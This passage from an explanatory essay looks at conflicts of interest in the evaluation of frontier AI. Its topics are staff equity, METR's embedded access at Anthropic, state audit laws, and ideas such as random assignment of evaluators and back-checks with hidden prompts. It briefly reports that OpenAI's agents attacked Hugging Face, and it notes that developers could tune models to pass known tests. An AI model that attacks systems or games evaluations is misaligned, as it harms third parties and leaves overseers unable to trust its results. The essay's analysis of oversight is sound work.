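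He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, and to give up the equity if he later decided he should. This is unusually candid, and being able to afford to leave should help. But he would have to make that later decision with the same judgment that the equity might distort.

Plans to donate the money don't remove the conflict either. According to one Anthropic employee, the company adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff pledge to charity, on up to half of their holdings. If the company also contributes shares, a pledge of shares worth $10 million gives the charity shares worth $40 million. Pledging then gives an employee who cares mainly about the charity more reason to want a high share price.

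The earlier experiments suggest that paying staff in cash instead of shares would remove some of the bias, but probably not the part that comes from working for one side. Another Anthropic employee with equity thinks that colleagues and a secure, high-status job distort their own thinking far more than the shares do. The employee may be right, though people are poor judges of what influences them.

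Switching evaluators from equity to cash may also leave some of their bias in place, since the bias in Chen and Gesche's experiment partly outlasted the bonus that caused it. If bias from equity persists in the same way, cash should work better for evaluators who have never held shares in the company than for those who give up their shares after years of approving releases.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

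AI companies can also bring in people who own no shares. But outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting informal procedures and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

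An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its employees. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those of METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research speed.

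According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a different objection in Global Security Mag, that six people can't audit a company of this kind. They can't read everything, but Gujarat's back-checks covered only a random fifth of the readings and may still have made auditors more honest. Six evaluators could have a similar effect if they choose what to examine and the company's staff can't predict it.

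METR has gone further than any audit firm in separating its income from the companies it assesses. It relies mainly on donations, has never taken funding from an AI company and refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* from August 2026. However, it makes significant free use of the companies' models, both to evaluate them and for its own research and engineering. Some of its donors also fund work on the dangers of AI, which could conceivably bias its judgments towards alarm.

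METR needs access to the companies more than it needs their money. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An evaluator who takes no fees can still fear losing future access, much as the auditor in DeAngelo's model fears losing future fees.

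The evaluators deserve credit for being open about this, as most of the professionals in earlier studies could not be. Their account is also direct evidence that refusing payment doesn't remove a company's influence. But the episode is not an example of unconscious bias, because the evaluators knew they were weighing the consequences.

The Indian Express also reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed a rule against evaluators working inside two AI companies at once, to protect trade secrets. The rule would make each evaluator more dependent on one company, which is the opposite of what Arruñada recommended for auditors.

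Close contact could also create loyalty. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which should help METR find problems. But auditors who identified more with a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, and embedded evaluators might start to see the company's decisions as its staff do.

Newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. CNA reports that evaluators at SecureBio's level need Anthropic's approval to publish, and that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. The E-Settle agents who hoped for future business were in a similar position, and some uncertain evidence suggested that they were the most eager to please.

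### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Governments have begun to ask for outside audits of AI companies, but so far the companies have a large role in them. An Illinois law, SB 315, covers developers of the most advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028 they must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company that commissions its own audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

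SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. If developers could choose among these organisations, they could look for the most lenient one, much as bond issuers shop for ratings.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page document doesn't specify how the companies should conduct it. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

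| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | METR, with limited redactions by Anthropic |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | Probably the developer | The developer, in summary |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A random draw | A central pool | The auditor reports to the factory and the regulator |

No AI company has copied the whole Gujarat reform. Donor funding for METR partly serves the same purpose as Gujarat's payment pool, because the company under review doesn't pay for the review. But donors can withdraw, and a single nonprofit can't audit every company. A regulator could charge each developer a fee and use the money to pay evaluators that the regulator assigns.

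Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could measure chimney gas. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and the companies want to limit who sees their secrets. Back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats a sample of the first one's tests, look easier to copy. The second evaluator could use hidden prompts, so the developer couldn't prepare the model for them. Google DeepMind staff have described a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research.
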